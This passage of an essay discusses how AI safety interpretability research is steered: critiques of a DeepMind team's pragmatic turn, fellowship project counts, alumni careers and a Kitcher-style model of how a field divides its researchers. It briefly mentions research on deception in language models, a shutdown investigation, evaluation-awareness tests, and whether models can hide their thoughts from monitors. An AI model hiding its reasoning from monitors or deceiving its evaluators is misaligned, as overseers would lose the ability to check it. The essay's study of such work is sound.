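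Lindsey had a different reservation about proxy tasks. His team finds them useful as a final check but not much help during the research. It tends to choose an interesting question and experiment until it finds something. In one MATS project that Lindsey supervised, fellows spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character was, without a clear goal, before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project early. Nanda and colleagues accept that the method works for Lindsey's team, but attribute this to its exceptional judgement and early access to new models, which most of their readers lack. Telling beginners to work the way an eminent researcher does may therefore be bad advice.

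Another complaint was that safety researchers had become too modest. In an online discussion of pragmatic interpretability, one critic argued that much of the field no longer aspired to work that could solve misalignment. He was mainly criticizing other research, which he considered less relevant than Nanda's, but he thought pragmatic interpretability could lose the same ambition. If many researchers each choose the most useful small improvement, perhaps nobody will attempt a large one.

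Some people had wanted researchers to work on other problems long before the DeepMind team changed course. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes a listener who asked, after a talk on interpretability, what the point of it was. Its author no longer considered interpretability a priority and thought that most of its proposed uses were easier to achieve by other means. One such use was to list every concept inside a model and look for dangerous ones. But a part of the network that recognises guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is simply good at spotting guns, because danger comes from how the parts work together and from what the model does in the world. The author also worried that successful interpretability would help companies build more capable AI, and argued that conceptual work on deception was more urgent.

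The critic also predicted that if DeepMind ever discovered deception in a language model, it would probably do so with ordinary prompting. The shutdown investigation supports this view of which methods work, though the team found confusion rather than deception. The Sonnet 4.5 case is evidence against it. Nanda and colleagues say that Anthropic could not easily have fixed its tests by writing more realistic ones, and that people skilled at working with a model's internals did fix them. The critic had doubted that steering could be relied on against deception, or that it even counted as interpretability, though the second doubt would not trouble the DeepMind team.

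This critique and the team's announcement both gave students reasons to leave the old programme, but they recommended different work. The critic wanted more attention to concepts and to preventing deception, while the team wanted people with interpretability skills to apply them to other safety problems. Nanda had commented on the critique before it was published, so he knew the objections more than two years before his team changed course. The team attributed the change to disappointing results and more capable models.

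### Who sets the mix of projects

A year after the call, on 2 December 2026, Garg published an analysis of what fellowships were offering newcomers. He collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. He compares a fellowship project to a bet, because it shows what a senior researcher thinks is worth a trainee's time. The method measures what mentors offer rather than what students want. It also counts a one-person project the same as a six-person stream, unless the analyst adjusts for size.

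SPAR, which pairs students with mentors for short research projects, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, a few months after the call. A project could carry several tags. Among the first 53 on the list, 12 were tagged international governance, 11 alignment, ten AI security, seven AI control and six mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability therefore appeared on 11% of this sample. That figure is not comparable with its 35% share of safety papers in Silva's count, because SPAR includes policy and biosecurity projects that would never appear at a machine learning conference.

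Four of the six interpretability projects addressed a specific worry about current models, such as whether they can hide their thoughts from a monitoring tool. The other two, on sparse representations and on how models represent beliefs, were closer to the older style. This looks like the balance Nanda and colleagues recommended, but is weak evidence that they caused it. Mentors had little time to respond before the spring round, and some were probably already moving that way for the same reasons. To show a change, someone would have to apply the same tags to SPAR's lists from before December 2025.

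Publication counts give an incomplete baseline. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* sorts papers by research agenda and lists 44 on sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, and three on pragmatic interpretability. But its definition of the pragmatic agenda closely follows the DeepMind team's wording, and earlier papers on steering or probing may appear under other headings. If the number of pragmatic papers later rises, researchers may have changed their work or only relabeled it.

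The SPAR list gives better evidence of how much a few mentors can shape the mix of projects. Two researchers at MIRI, Aaron Scher and Robi Rahman, proposed five of the 12 international governance projects in the sample. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, proposed three of the five on biosecurity. If these three mentors had not taken part that spring, students would have had many fewer projects to choose from in both areas, whatever their interests.

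At MATS, too, the choice starts with the mentors. MATS's *Stream overview* explains that each stream has its own research agenda and that people apply to particular mentors. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written from inside MATS, says that the programme selects fellows "to fit established mentors". It argues that MATS is a poor training ground for people who might start a new line of research, because that can take years and the main programme lasts only ten weeks. Fellows do have some freedom, since they either propose a project when they apply or work one out with the mentor after they get in, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an account by an unsuccessful applicant. The same applicant spent 22 hours on the process, including 13 on material for individual streams. Spending that much time on an application gives students a reason to choose mentors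 who are likely to accept them.

Competition for places makes students' preferences matter even less. As in radiology, when some applicants stay away, others take their places. Applications to MATS are growing much faster than places, so most popular streams would probably still fill if a famous researcher's advice sent half of their applicants elsewhere. A message to students can then change the mix of research they do only if it leaves a stream with almost no applicants, or if mentors notice the lack of interest and offer something else.

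A message to mentors can immediately change the mix of projects young researchers work on. This may be the main way the DeepMind team influences beginners, because its members are mentors and illustrate their advice with MATS projects they supervised. When Nanda offers a pragmatic project instead of one on a tiny model, the fellow who takes it changes course whether or not the argument convinced them. The call therefore combines a public statement with gatekeeping, and we cannot separate their effects by counting projects.

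Some programmes still offer mentoring in mechanistic interpretability, though the label may now cover the kind of work that the DeepMind team recommends. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal's call for applicants, includes it among its mentors' topics. Anthropic lists it as one of six areas in its own fellowship, along with areas such as scalable oversight and AI security. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it.

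### Where the fellows went

What mentors offer matters more if fellows stay in the field afterwards. A researcher compiled the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The estimate relied partly on AI tools and on personal judgement about what counts as AI safety. It is probably too high, because people who leave the field have less reason to list an old fellowship on their profile. The dataset included 218 people from MATS, which claimed 446 alumni.

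Fellows often encounter more than one set of mentors. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, before or after the one that put them in the dataset. MATS alumni were more likely to have done another fellowship before MATS (15.1%) than after it (6.9%). At ERA, another research fellowship, the pattern was reversed, with 9.5% doing another fellowship before and 20.2% after. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, so three of the four programmes in Garg's analysis share some trainees. These counts leave out many moves, because people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes.

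The profiles do not show whether fellows keep working on their first mentor's topic. Many probably do in the short term, since Pivotal reports that about 70% of its recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. Matching alumni to the projects they joined and to their later papers could show what happens after that. If most alumni stay with their first topic, the projects a mentor offers one summer could influence the field for years. The mix of starter projects matters much less if alumni move on easily, as Amodei expected of people who started with modest safety problems.

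### How a field should divide its people

These choices affect few people compared with AI research as a whole. In Silva's data, the latest to give such a figure, safety papers made up 6.4% of those accepted by leading conferences in 2025. Interpretability accounted for about 1.1% of all accepted papers from 2020 to 2025. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, estimated that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well, a figure that includes many who do no technical research. In a field this small, a well-known researcher who persuades a hundred people to switch approaches has changed what a noticeable part of the workforce does.

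The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this kind of problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He pointed out that a community of scientists can do better when some members pursue an approach they all consider less promising, because of diminishing returns. The first few people on a problem improve its chance of success far more than the hundredth does.

Consider 100 researchers who can work on either of two approaches to the same problem. If *n* people work on the first approach, its chance of success is 0.5(1 − *e*^(−*n*/20)). The second approach is less promising, and with *m* people its chance is 0.3(1 − *e*^(−*m*/20)). The two succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one works is

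1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two chances of success.

| Researchers on first / second approach | First works | Second works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 49.7% | 0% | 49.7% |
| 80 / 20 | 49.1% | 19.0% | 58.7% |
| 60 / 40 | 47.5% | 25.9% | 61.1% |
| 40 / 60 | 43.2% | 28.5% | 59.4% |
| 20 / 80 | 31.6% | 29.5% | 51.7% |
| 0 / 100 | 0% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

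The best division is very close to 60/40. Suppose the field starts there and a trusted senior figure announces that the first approach is better. This is true, since the first approach is more likely to succeed for any given number of people. If everyone acts on it, the 40 people who switch raise the first approach's chance of success only from 47.5% to 49.7%. But they also end work on the second approach, which had a 25.9% chance of success and would have worked in many of the cases where the first one failed. The chance that at least one approach succeeds falls from 61% to 50%.

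The same announcement could help a field that had started with too many people on the second approach. From a 20/80 split, moving 40 people to the first approach would raise the chance of success from 52% to 61%. Moving all 80 would lower it to just under 50%, so even a field that badly needs to change direction can overcorrect. This is why Nanda and colleagues' qualification about the additional researcher matters. Advising more people to switch can be right even when advising everyone to switch would be wrong, but a speaker has little control over which advice the audience hears or how many people act on it.

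Kitcher also noticed that ambition can protect a field from this kind of crowding. Suppose that researchers care only about credit, and that everyone who worked on a successful approach shares the credit equally. If all 100 work on the first approach, each can expect 0.497 ÷ 100, or about 0.005 units of credit. The first person to switch to the second approach would have a 1.5% chance of success and would not have to share the credit, so switching would triple that person's expected reward. People would keep switching until the split reached about 66/34, which gives a 60.9% chance of success, almost as good as the best possible division. Students who leave a crowded topic for selfish reasons can therefore help the field. Trust in a famous researcher may do harm if it overrides that motive, or if hiring committees reward people for following the fashion.

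The real choice between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability differs from this example in several ways. Both approaches rely on similar tools and could fail for the same reason, so spreading people across them gives less protection than if they were independent. They also help each other, because pragmatic researchers use techniques that came out of more ambitious work, and theorists can learn from practical failures what they have misunderstood. Researchers have different skills, and a mathematician who would add little to an experimental team might be valuable on a theory. Success may also come in degrees or arrive too late to be useful, and either kind of work could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

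The model's largest omission is uncertainty about the two chances of success, which it treats as known. In practice, a field learns them by having people try. Nanda's team reached its verdict on sparse autoencoders only after working on them for much of 2024, and thinks it could have reached one sooner with better tests. If an eminent sceptic had talked everyone out of the technique in 2023, the field would have saved that effort but not learned whether the sceptic was right.
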